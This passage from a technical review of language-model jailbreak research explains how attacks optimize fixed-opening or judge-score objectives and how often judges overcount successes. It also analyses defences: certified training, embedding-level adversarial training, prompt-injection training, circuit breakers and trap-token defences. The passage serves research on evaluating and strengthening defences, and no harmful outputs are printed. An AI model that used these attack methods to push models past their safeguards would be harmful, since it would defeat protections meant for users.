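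Attempts that reached a lower loss were no more successful, and more than 80 percent still failed at low loss. Outright refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but incomplete and useless answers became more common.

A low loss is not zero, so a better search might have helped. To rule this out, Zhu and colleagues inserted the opening into the model's response themselves and let the model continue. This makes $p(a \mid q)$ equal to 1 and the loss exactly zero, so the success rate is $P(H \mid a, q)$. Outright refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than under the ordinary attack. The attack still usually failed with the surrogate at its optimum, which is a specification gap.

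The fixed opening also made it harder for the attack to lower the loss on Llama 3, which seldom begins its answers that way. A more natural opening gave lower losses and more successes. With openings chosen separately for each model, the attack's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 16 to 70 percent, according to a judge that Zhu and colleagues built. They add that none of the models produced materially harmful information that was not already on the internet. All four models are now old, and these failure rates may not apply to current ones.

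### Optimizing a judge's score

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced the fixed opening with a judge's score. Their objective is the average score of the model's responses:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid q)}\big[r(y)\big]$$

Here $r(y)$ is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how harmful the response $y$ is. If the judge is calibrated, so that for example 70 percent of the responses it rates 0.7 are harmful, the average rating equals the ideal objective $P_H(q)$. The attack uses policy gradient to optimize the prompt. The fixed-opening objective is the special case in which the only response sampled is the opening, with $r(y) = 1$. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, proved more generally that the gradient of the logarithm of the average rating equals the average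 gradient of the log-likelihood over responses drawn in proportion to their probability times their rating.

A well-defended model gives almost no harmful responses at the start of an attack, which leaves policy gradient with almost no signal. Geisler and colleagues therefore add some responses that the model did not produce by random sampling, such as the old fixed opening. This biases the estimate, and they acknowledge that the loss they use is not strictly consistent. Even without that bias, the objective would be consistent only for the judge's score, not for actual harm.

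They tested it on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests that comes with its own judge. The new objective raised the success rate of a widely used attack from 35 to 73 percent on Llama 3 8B and from 32 to 56 percent on Llama 2 7B. The largest relative change in measured success rate, from 2 to 50 percent, was against circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text when it encounters unsafe content.

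That comparison changes more than the objective. The 50 percent figure covers only requests for which Geisler and colleagues had already jailbroken the undefended model, and the attack started from the harmful responses obtained that way. Their other results on the circuit-breaker model separate the effect of the objective from the effects of these other changes.

| Starting response | Maximizing its likelihood | Maximizing the judge's score |
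|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's fixed opening | 2% | 23% |
| Opening fitted to undefended Llama 3, by the method of Zhu and colleagues | 14% | 48% |
| Harmful response from undefended Llama 3 | Not reported | 50% (subset of requests) |

Changing only the objective raised the attack's success rate from 2 to 23 percent, and changing only the opening raised it to 14 percent. Judged by any of the other figures, a developer who relied on the 2 percent figure would have badly overestimated the defence on this measure. Each step took two to eleven times as long with the new objective, but when both objectives were given the same running time on undefended Llama 3, the new one still did better at most of the times compared, so extra computation does not obviously explain the gains.

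A more serious concern is that HarmBench's judge supplied both the reward and the final score. If that judge wrongly labels some type of harmless response as harmful, the attack can learn to elicit such responses, and they will count as successes in the final score.

Geisler and colleagues also ran a variant that partly addresses this. It used a different attack algorithm, with a smaller judge for the reward and HarmBench's main judge for the final score. With responses cut off at 128 tokens, the new objective raised the average success rate across five undefended models by 18 percentage points according to the smaller judge, but by only 9 according to the main judge. On Llama 3, the success rate according to the main judge fell from 55 to 48 percent. When the main judge scored responses of up to 512 tokens, the average gain was 16 points. Most of the improvement therefore carries over to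 longer responses and a second judge, although the smaller judge gave inflated scores at equal length. Both judges come from the same benchmark and may share mistakes.

### How accurate the judges are

Zhu and colleagues had already found a problem with judges by labeling responses by hand. On Gemma 2, people counted about 10 percent of the attacks as successful, while automatic judges counted up to nearly 40 percent. The judges overcounted incomplete and useless answers, which newer models gave more often, but not outright refusals. Zhu and colleagues suggest that developers had built the judges using older models' responses, most of which were clear refusals or clearly harmful.

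Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on a much larger set of labels. They attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 HarmBench requests, and scored every response with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. People then rated the responses that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and obtained another 4,272 through a labelling service, 6,642 in total. Labellers rated each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. Instructions that would not work in practice also counted, so the standard was looser than that of Zhu and colleagues.

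Even so, people rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful, or 22 percent. The paper gives the total in one place as 6,442, but the two parts add up to 6,642. It also prints 78 percent beside the 1,437, but the percentages are almost certainly swapped, because the paper reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm. If so, nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's reported successes were false.

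Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack. Random guessing would therefore be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 53 or 57 percent (the paper gives both figures), and it varied with the model and attack. For example, on requests with no adversarial changes, HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45 percent of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

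Changing the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" would not have solved this. The area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on any single cutoff, is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the judge JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.64 on responses to a fixed-opening attack and 0.48 on responses to the judge-score attack of Geisler and colleagues. We would expect this difference if optimizing a judge's score tends to produce responses that judges score incorrectly, but the result covers only one judge on one model.

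Human-rated harm did not clearly rise between the early and late stages of optimizing the attacks, and the judges did not become more accurate.

The study's main limitation is that people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. An attack may well turn refusals into harmful answers, but the refusals never entered the labelled set, so the average harm of labelled responses could stay flat while harmful answers became much more frequent overall. Schwinn and colleagues themselves favour the explanation that attacks make models refuse less without making their answers more harmful. The study also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

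The selection also affects the comparison with a coin flip. Suppose that 90 of 100 responses are plain refusals, and a judge labels all of those correctly but only half of the other 10. Its accuracy on the whole test is 95 percent, even though it does no better than chance on the harder responses. The high agreement with people in earlier validation studies is therefore consistent with the low accuracy that Schwinn and colleagues found.

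Refusals are easy to judge, but some judges are also accurate on a test set without them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. The second set contains 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of them refusals. The best judge, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the response on each one. It matched the human labels for 92.3 percent of responses in the first set and 95.2 percent in the second. StrongREJECT matched 89.5 and 93.0 percent.

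Accuracy makes judges look better than they are on the second set, because people labelled only 73 of the 330 responses as successful attacks. A judge that called every response harmless would be right 78 percent of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5 percent accurate on this set, but its precision, the share of flagged responses that people also labelled as successful attacks, was only 64.7 percent.

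Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. Mu ran the prompted judges, including StrongREJECT, on a newer 27-billion-parameter model, whereas Schwinn and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT. No first judge had removed the easy cases from Mu's responses. Neither of Mu's datasets includes the judge-score attack on which JailJudge did worst. Together, the studies suggest that a good judge can be accurate on ordinary attacks, but they don't establish how accurate it remains when an attack optimizes against it.

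### Correcting the success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of how often attacks succeed according to an ideal criterion. The judge is an imperfect stand-in for that criterion. Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and both measurements are valid. For example, success in one attempt and success in the best of 100 attempts are different quantities, even if papers call both "attack success rate".

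If people have labelled a sample of the flagged responses, the simplest correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. A reported rate of 90 percent at a precision of 0.3 becomes 27 percent. Schwinn and colleagues found that such corrections can reverse a ranking of attacks. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected rate.

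False alarms become more likely as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, but a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of its responses. If an attacker makes 100 attempts per request and any flagged response counts as a success, the expected success rate is 63 percent.

Multiplying by precision assumes that each successful request rests on one flagged response. If there are several, the evidence is stronger. At a precision of 0.3, the chance that at least one of $N$ independent flagged responses is truly harmful is

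$$1 - 0.7^N$$

which is 30 percent for one response and 83 percent for five. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, average this chance over all requests:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{z=1}^{B} \Big[1 - (1 - \hat p)^{K_z}\Big]$$

Here $B$ is the number of requests, $K_z$ is the number of flagged responses to request $z$, and $\hat p$ is the estimated precision. If 9 of 10 requests have five flagged responses each and the tenth has none, the corrected rate at a precision of 0.3 is 75 percent. If those nine requests have only one flagged response each, the rate is 27 percent.

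The formula assumes that the judge's errors on different responses to the same request are independent. But a judge that misreads one response may misread the others in the same way. In the extreme case, all the flagged responses to 30 percent of the flagged requests are harmful, and none of the others are. The precision is still 0.3, but the true success rate is 27 percent however many responses the judge flags per request. With five flags per request, a precision of 0.3 could therefore mean a true rate of 75 percent if the errors are independent, or 27 percent in the extreme case. Labelling several responses to the same request would show which figure is closer.

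The score cutoff for counting an attack as successful can matter as much as the correction. Limbach and colleagues tested a repeated-sampling attack against the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3. The attack succeeded on 55 percent of requests when they counted StrongREJECT scores above 0.5 as successes, and on 5 percent when they counted only scores above 0.8. They used the higher cutoff for their main results because it produces fewer false alarms.

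Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. A judge that catches 90 percent of harmful responses and passes 90 percent of harmless ones has a precision of 90 percent when half of the responses are harmful, but only 32 percent when 5 percent are harmful. Someone who measures precision on an undefended model and applies it to a well-defended one will therefore correct too little for false positives, even if the judge is equally good at recognizing harm in both.

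None of these corrections deals with harmful responses that the judge misses. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges with human labels on the same 596 responses from HarmBench. People rated about 45 percent of the responses as harmful. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small chat models that Gao prompted to act as judges. Recall is the share of harmful responses that a judge catches. The two columns on the right are calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures.

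| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report | After multiplying by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the classifier, whose main fault is false alarms. The chat models already count too few successes, so the correction either leaves their estimate unchanged or moves it further from the truth. The 3 percent and 53 percent figures describe the same responses, but Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions, and larger models with better prompts might miss far fewer successes.

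A fuller correction uses both kinds of error. Let $t$ be the true success rate, $s$ the judge's recall, and $c$ its specificity, the share of harmless responses that it correctly clears. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out, the rate $R$ that the judge reports is on average

$$R = t\,s + (1 - t)(1 - c)$$

The first term counts the harmful responses that the judge catches and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for $t$ gives the estimate that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, with recall and specificity measured on a human-labelled sample:

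$$t = \frac{R + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

This correction can raise a success rate as well as lower it. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combines three automatic evaluators, whose combined judgments matched human labels on 89 percent of 600 examples. The evaluators wrongly flagged only 2.3 percent of the harmless responses but missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks, and 33 percent of those in biology. With these error rates, a reported success rate of 40 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 51 percent. The two errors cancel out when the true rate is about 9 percent, and above that the reported rate is too low, which makes models look safer than they are.

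The formula fails when a judge performs close to chance, because recall and specificity then add up to about 1 and the denominator is near zero. With a recall of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate changes the estimate by 20 points. This kind of correction cannot recover the success rate for a judge like JailJudge on the judge-optimized responses, so people would have to label the responses directly.

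### Second judges and human checks

A precaution that takes less work is to optimize against one judge and score the results with another. Limbach and colleagues trained an attack to raise StrongREJECT's score, then compared it with its untrained version on 40 held-out requests. Averaged over eight targets, including several defended models, training raised the success rate from 37 to 70 percent when measured by StrongREJECT, but from 60 to 70 percent when measured by HarmBench's judge.

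That difference arises partly because HarmBench's judge already put the untrained attack's success rate at around 90 percent on some undefended models, which left little room for improvement. The defended models are more informative. On a version of Llama 3 with one kind of adversarial training, success rose from 23 to 53 percent according to StrongREJECT and from 28 to 53 percent according to HarmBench's judge, so nearly all the gain remained under the second judge. On the circuit-breaker version, success rose from 25 to 72 percent according to StrongREJECT, but only from 50 to 60 percent according to HarmBench's judge.

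Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. Three of the judges were each right only 17 to 30 percent of the time on responses that the other three had mislabelled. If their errors were independent, they would have been right about as often as on the full set, a little over half the time. A second judge can therefore catch only attacks that exploit a weakness it doesn't share with the first.

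Limbach and colleagues therefore also had one of their researchers label flagged responses, without knowing which attack or defence had produced each one. The untrained attack on the circuit-breaker model had a success rate of 36.7 percent according to StrongREJECT, but only 11.7 percent after the researcher labelled all 65 flagged responses. Correcting for precision also lowered the trained attack's success rate, especially on this model, but it remained clearly above the untrained attack's.

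These labels also bear on the earlier jump from 2 to 50 percent. When Limbach and colleagues tested the circuit-breaker model, a fixed-opening attack never succeeded, but human labels confirmed harmful responses to 11.7 percent of requests under a different attack. The near-zero result had therefore overstated the defence's robustness. The size of the gap is less certain, because Geisler and colleagues' 50 percent comes from the same automatic judge that their attack was optimizing, and they note that the defended model's responses often degenerate into stuttering text towards the end.

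## Defences trained on substitutes for real attacks

Nobody can compute how close a large model is to withstanding every permitted attack, so developers train against substitutes. Some use a mathematical bound on the worst case, some use artificial attacks that take less compute to find than real ones, and some change quantities inside the model that they associate with harmful output. A newer kind of defence targets the loss that attackers minimize.

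### Certified training

Adversarial training uses the most damaging change that an attack algorithm finds, which may be milder than the worst one that exists. Certified training instead overestimates the damage an attack can do. It calculates limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed under any permitted change to the image, then adjusts the parameters until those limits rule out a wrong label.

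The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. Take a neuron with two inputs, 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker who can change each by up to 0.1. The neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2 - 0.2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On the original inputs the sum in brackets is 0.2. The attacker can move it by at most $2 \times 0.1 + 3 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ in either direction, so it lies between −0.3 and 0.7, and the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.7. For a whole layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$, whose inputs lie within $r$ of their central values $c$, the same calculation is

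$$Wc + b - |W|r \;\le\; Wx + b \;\le\; Wc + b + |W|r$$

Repeating this through every layer gives a lower limit $l_y$ on the score of the correct class and an upper limit $u_j$ on the score of each wrong class. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy of these pessimistic scores:

$$L_{\mathrm{cert}} = -\log \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{u_j}}$$

If this loss is below $\ln 2$ on an image, no permitted change can alter the label, and the image counts as certified. A higher loss does not prove that one can, because intervals ignore how neurons depend on each other. For example, if the network contains two copies of the neuron above and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −0.7 and 0.7. Tighter methods avoid much of this error by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its inputs instead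 of constants.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether tighter bounds, which certify more images on a given network, also work better in training. They trained the same small network on handwritten digits with five kinds of bound. To measure each bound's tightness, they used a separate, ordinarily trained network, plotted the share of images certified against the size of the permitted change, and took the area under the curve.

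| Bound | Tightness | Images certified after training | Loss free of jumps | Low sensitivity to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

Training with the loosest bound, IBP, produced the best network. The comparison with hBox clearly shows that this is an optimization gap. hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. The network trained with IBP would therefore have scored at least 86.8 percent under hBox, but training with hBox produced a different network that scored 83.7 percent. Jovanović and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfect optimizer, training with a strictly tighter bound could never do worse.

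Their explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to descend. They illustrate the jumps with a one-parameter network that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, where $w$ is the parameter and the attacker can choose any $x$ from −1 to 1. For every $w$ between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is exactly 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with one of two straight lines and switches between them at $w = 0$. Its lower bound on the output is 1 up to the switch and equals $w$ just above it, so the bound drops from 1 to 0 there. The slope before the drop is zero, so the gradient does not indicate that the drop is there.

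Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds are as a function of the weights. As the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear, while those of CROWN and DeepZ are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

Two yes/no properties could match five results by chance. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more direct test by deliberately loosening IBP's intervals and adding jumps. Training with the loosened intervals and no jumps certified 80.0 percent of images. A slightly tighter version with a few jumps certified 81.8 percent, but one with about the same tightness and many more jumps certified only 57.0 percent. Tighter intervals therefore help, but enough jumps outweigh the benefit.

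If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should help. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at one setting of the parameters with its average over random settings nearby:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big]$$

The average has a slope everywhere, even where $L$ jumps, for the same reason that a random mixture of networks gives the 0-1 loss a usable gradient. One of the two algorithms compares the loss when random noise is added to the parameters with the loss when the same noise is subtracted, so it doesn't have to compute the slope of the bound. The amount of noise matters because too little leaves the bad local optima in place and too much moves the best point.

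On handwritten digits with small permitted changes, smoothing raised the certified share from 90.0 to 91.5 percent for DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN, and lowered it from 91.2 to 87.0 percent for IBP. Balauca and colleagues certified all of these networks with the same strong verifier, so differences in verification do not explain the new ranking. IBP's fall suggests that the noisy search is a weaker optimizer in general, and that training with the tight bound improved despite this. Only the smoothed runs started from an adversarially trained network, which may account for part of the change.

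Smoothing has not fully closed the gap. With larger permitted changes, ordinary IBP training still certified the most images, with 77.2 percent of digits (compared with 74.3 percent for smoothed DeepPoly) and 25.7 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs (compared with 22.2 percent). Tight bounds also take a lot of computation. At a permitted change of 2/255, smoothed DeepPoly certified 54.9 percent of CIFAR-10 images with a network of 281,000 parameters, more than any other method compared on that network. An interval-based method reached 63.2 percent with a network of 17 million parameters, which is too large for DeepPoly training.

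The paradox does not always hold. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* that training with tighter bounds produced better networks when the permitted changes were small, or when the limit on the attacker applied to the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of to each pixel.

They also found that certified training, which gives a proof for each certified image, usually did worse than adversarial training against actual attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method's error rate was up to 25 percentage points higher on unaltered images and up to 15 points higher under AutoAttack. They tentatively attribute this to neurons like the one in the example above, whose input could be positive or negative depending on the attack. The bounds are loosest for these neurons, so the loss penalizes networks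 that are in fact robust, and a better optimizer would not remove that penalty.

### Attacking embeddings instead of text

Language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than these networks, and their developers train on attacks instead of bounds. Searching for text attacks is slow. According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the fastest gradient-based searches take about one GPU-minute per example. A single pass over the paper's 19,157 training examples would therefore take about 320 GPU-hours.

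Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over text. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and numbers can change by small amounts even though tokens can't. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful request $x$, $y$ a harmful response and $\tilde y$ a safe one. An inner loop looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes the harmful response most likely:

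$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; \log p_\theta(y \mid E(x) + \delta)$$

This takes a few gradient steps, as PGD does on images. An outer loop then changes the model's parameters so that, with $\delta^*$ in place, the harmful response becomes less likely and the safe one more likely. A second term, with a weight $\alpha$ setting the balance, keeps the model useful on ordinary requests $x'$ with good answers $y'$:

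$$\min_\theta \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x) + \delta^*) - \log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid E(x) + \delta^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports training times of 13 to 17 minutes for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues needed 18 hours on 16 GPUs to train a model of that size on text attacks. The tasks and datasets differ, so the comparison is only rough.

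The training attack is a substitute in two ways. It maximizes the likelihood of one fixed response, which has the weaknesses described in the previous section. It also produces embeddings that usually match no token, so nobody could type them. A real attacker replaces or adds whole tokens, and the small region around one token's embedding may not contain the embedding of any other token. It is therefore not obvious that robustness within these regions protects against text attacks at all.

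Fu and Wang offer the first theoretical argument that it does. They study a simplified transformer that receives $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and must predict the answer to a new one. Training perturbs the embeddings by up to $\epsilon$. At test time an attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves, each by up to $\rho$. They prove that the error under this attack is at most

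$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix (how strongly it stretches its input in each direction) and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger $\epsilon$ in training lowers this bound, so perturbing embeddings can help against changes to the input.

This makes the transfer plausible but does not come close to guaranteeing it for chatbots. The result covers a linear model on a regression task, trained on a simpler upper bound instead of the actual adversarial loss. A falling upper bound doesn't prove that the error falls, and the embedding matrix in the bound is learned in training, so it may change with $\epsilon$.

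In their experiments on Mistral 7B, continuous adversarial training cut the success rate of a suffix-search attack from 75 to 7 percent, but it also cut the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to an older reference model's from 91 to 16 percent. The theory suggests keeping the singular values close together. Adding a term to encourage this raised the preference rate from 37 to 65 percent on Vicuna 7B but lowered it from 46 to 30 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

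Chen and colleagues had less success with embeddings in October 2026. They were defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads. They started from a defence trained on fixed text attacks with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that a later section explains. They then added ten adjustable embeddings to each hidden instruction, in one of three positions, and optimized them for five or ten steps. None of the six configurations beat training on the fixed text attacks, and one of them cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 47 to 26 percent.

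This result is weaker than it looks because of how it was tested. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B. The fixed test uses six prepared templates per example, while the adaptive test allows up to 800 attempts to find a successful injection.

| Training, all with the DPO loss | Fixed test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended model) | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Fixed text attacks | 1.8% | 89.1% |
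| Embedding attacks, six configurations | 2.2–7.0% | Not reported |
| Text attacks found by search during training | 2.3% | 29.2% |

On the fixed test, training on searched text attacks also looks slightly worse than training on fixed ones, although it makes the model far more robust against an adaptive attacker. The fixed test therefore can't show whether training on embedding attacks helped. More steps lowered the success rate in all three positions, so longer optimization might have lowered it further. The loss of general ability is a stronger objection.

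### Training prompts and the population of harmful requests

A model can withstand every small perturbation of its training prompts and still fail when someone phrases a request differently. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the larger gap. Their motivating examples are models that resist elaborate optimized attacks but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

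The goal is a low population risk, which is the average worst-case loss over the true distribution of harmful prompts and responses. Training minimizes the same average over a fixed dataset. A stronger inner loop finds more damaging perturbations of the prompts in that dataset, but it does not address requests that the dataset leaves out.

Their remedy, distributional adversarial training, generates more prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model predicts a response from a prompt, but a diffusion model can also fill in missing earlier text, so it can start from a harmful response and write prompts that might have led to it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and ran continuous adversarial training on those.

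They prove that if the generator's prompts differ from the true ones by at most $\eta$ on average (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1), and the loss never exceeds $B$ in size, then the risk under the generator is within $2B\eta$ of the population risk. At $\eta = 1$ this bound allows any possible gap. Nobody can measure $\eta$, because nobody knows the true distribution of harmful requests, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B.

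| Training | Suffix search | Rewriting by another model | Many random edits | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous, original prompts | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Continuous, diffusion-written prompts | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The same continuously trained model looks nearly perfect against one attack and nearly defenceless against another. The two kinds of training also protect against different attacks, which supports the claim that finding the inner maximum and choosing prompts are separate problems.

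It is less clear how far the remedy generalizes. The attack in the diffusion column writes prompts by the same method that produced the training data, so the fall from 88 to 32 percent partly reflects training on similar prompts. Under the other attacks in the table, the combined method is about level with continuous training alone. The tests also omit the translations and past-tense requests that motivate the argument. They use StrongREJECT with a cutoff of 0.5 as the judge. In the study by Schwinn and colleagues, people rejected most of the successes this judge reported, so the true rates may be lower throughout.

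One comparison suggests that the choice of prompts matters more than their number. The diffusion attack succeeded on 61 percent of requests after training on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour, compared with 22 percent after training on the 16 most effective. Both models answered harmless questions at the same rate.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024 as a defence that doesn't simulate attacks at all. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a representation, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. Circuit-breaker training changes these representations on harmful text and preserves them on ordinary text. Let $h_0$ be the original model's representation at a chosen layer and $h_\theta$ that of the model in training. With harmful text $x_h$ and ordinary text $x_r$, the loss is

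$$L = c_h \max\big(0, \cos(h_\theta(x_h), h_0(x_h))\big) + c_r\, \big\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the first term falls to zero once the representation of harmful text has turned at least 90 degrees. The second term penalizes any change on ordinary text. During training, the weight $c_h$ shrinks and $c_r$ grows.

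The loss does not measure what the model writes. Its use as a defence depends partly on the assumption that new attacks produce internal representations similar to those of the harmful training text, however different the prompts look. The method is attractive because there may be far fewer ways to represent a harmful answer than to ask for one. The assumption may fail for attacks that produce the same answer through different internal representations. In tests by Hu and colleagues, attack success ranged from 3 to 92 percent depending on the attack.

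The other assumption is that turning a representation away destroys the model's ability to act on it. The loss doesn't guarantee this. In two dimensions, suppose the original representation is $(3, 4)$. Moving it to $(-4, 3)$ brings the first term to zero, but so does moving it to $(-3, -4)$, which holds the same information with the signs reversed. Later layers that had adapted to the reversal could produce the same harmful answer. In practice they usually haven't adapted, and the output becomes incoherent, but this depends on how training happens to go, since the loss is the same in both cases. This is a specification gap, though nobody has shown that it explains the successful attacks.

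### Defences aimed at the attacker's loss

Most automatic attacks minimize the fixed-opening loss from the previous section, so a defender can make that loss misleading without changing the harmful behaviour. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence of this type, since renamed Snare, against attacks that add an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request.

The defender chooses 100 rare "trap" tokens. Let $J(s)$ be the attacker's loss with a random suffix $s$, and $J(s')$ the loss after swapping some trap tokens into that suffix. Two of the training terms are

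$$L_1 = \max\big(0,\; J(s') - J(s) + \gamma\big), \qquad L_2 = \ell_{\mathrm{safe}} - J(s')$$

where $\gamma$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{safe}}$ are constants. $L_1$ is zero only if the trap suffix has the lower loss by at least $\gamma$, so a search will tend to move towards it. $L_2$ falls as the trap suffix's loss rises, so that arriving there doesn't produce a harmful answer. Training can satisfy both by raising the attacker's loss everywhere, but less on trap suffixes. Two more terms make trap tokens look like the best substitution to a gradient-based search, and make the model answer trap suffixes with harmless text that isn't a refusal. Some attacks stop as soon as they see no refusal, and these then stop too early.

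The abstract of *TrapSuffix* puts the average attack success rate below 0.01 percent, but the results give it as a fraction, 0.01, which is about 1 percent. The rate for undefended models is 53 percent. The 1 percent figure leaves out most of the harmful answers, because Du and colleagues count an attack as defeated if its prompt contains trap tokens, which would let the defender trace it. They record 124 successful jailbreaks, of which 109 were traceable. If these come from all 1,500 attempts (three models, five attacks and 100 requests), the models gave a harmful answer about 8 percent of the time. That is still a large improvement, but attackers receive the harmful answer even when they can be traced. The threshold for tracing is also loose enough that up to a fifth of ordinary prompts could exceed it.

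Du and colleagues' adaptive tests are narrow, covering one attack on one model with 25 requests. The attacker either knew the trap tokens and avoided them or ran for up to 4,000 steps, and never succeeded. But zero successes in 25 is compatible with a true success rate of about 11 percent, and the same attack had succeeded on only 4 of 25 requests with no defence. More importantly, the attacker still minimized the loss that the defence had reshaped. Attacks that maximize a judge's score or rewrite the request in plain language wouldn't depend on that loss. Du and colleagues place attacks without an iterative search outside the scope of their defence.

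It is also unclear which part of the training provides the protection. Removing any one or two of the four trap terms left the measured success rate at zero. The comparison did not include a model trained only on the ordinary instruction data, so some of the effect could come from fine-tuning in general.

### Evidence that a defence protects the goal

As with gradient masking on images, a failed search against a reshaped loss doesn't show that no attack exists. Attacks from elsewhere can help settle whether one does. Du and colleagues tried suffixes that had worked on the undefended models against the defended ones and reported a success rate of zero. This is better evidence than their adaptive tests, because the traps didn't affect the search that found those suffixes. But the suffixes may have failed only because they were written for a different model, so it would help to try suffixes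 from many sources and count every harmful answer, traceable or not.

A tester can also vary the attack's objective. If a defence stops attacks optimised for a fixed opening but not attacks optimised for a high score from a judge, it protects only against the surrogate. Hu and colleagues report the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, which prevents a developer from selecting only the most favourable result.

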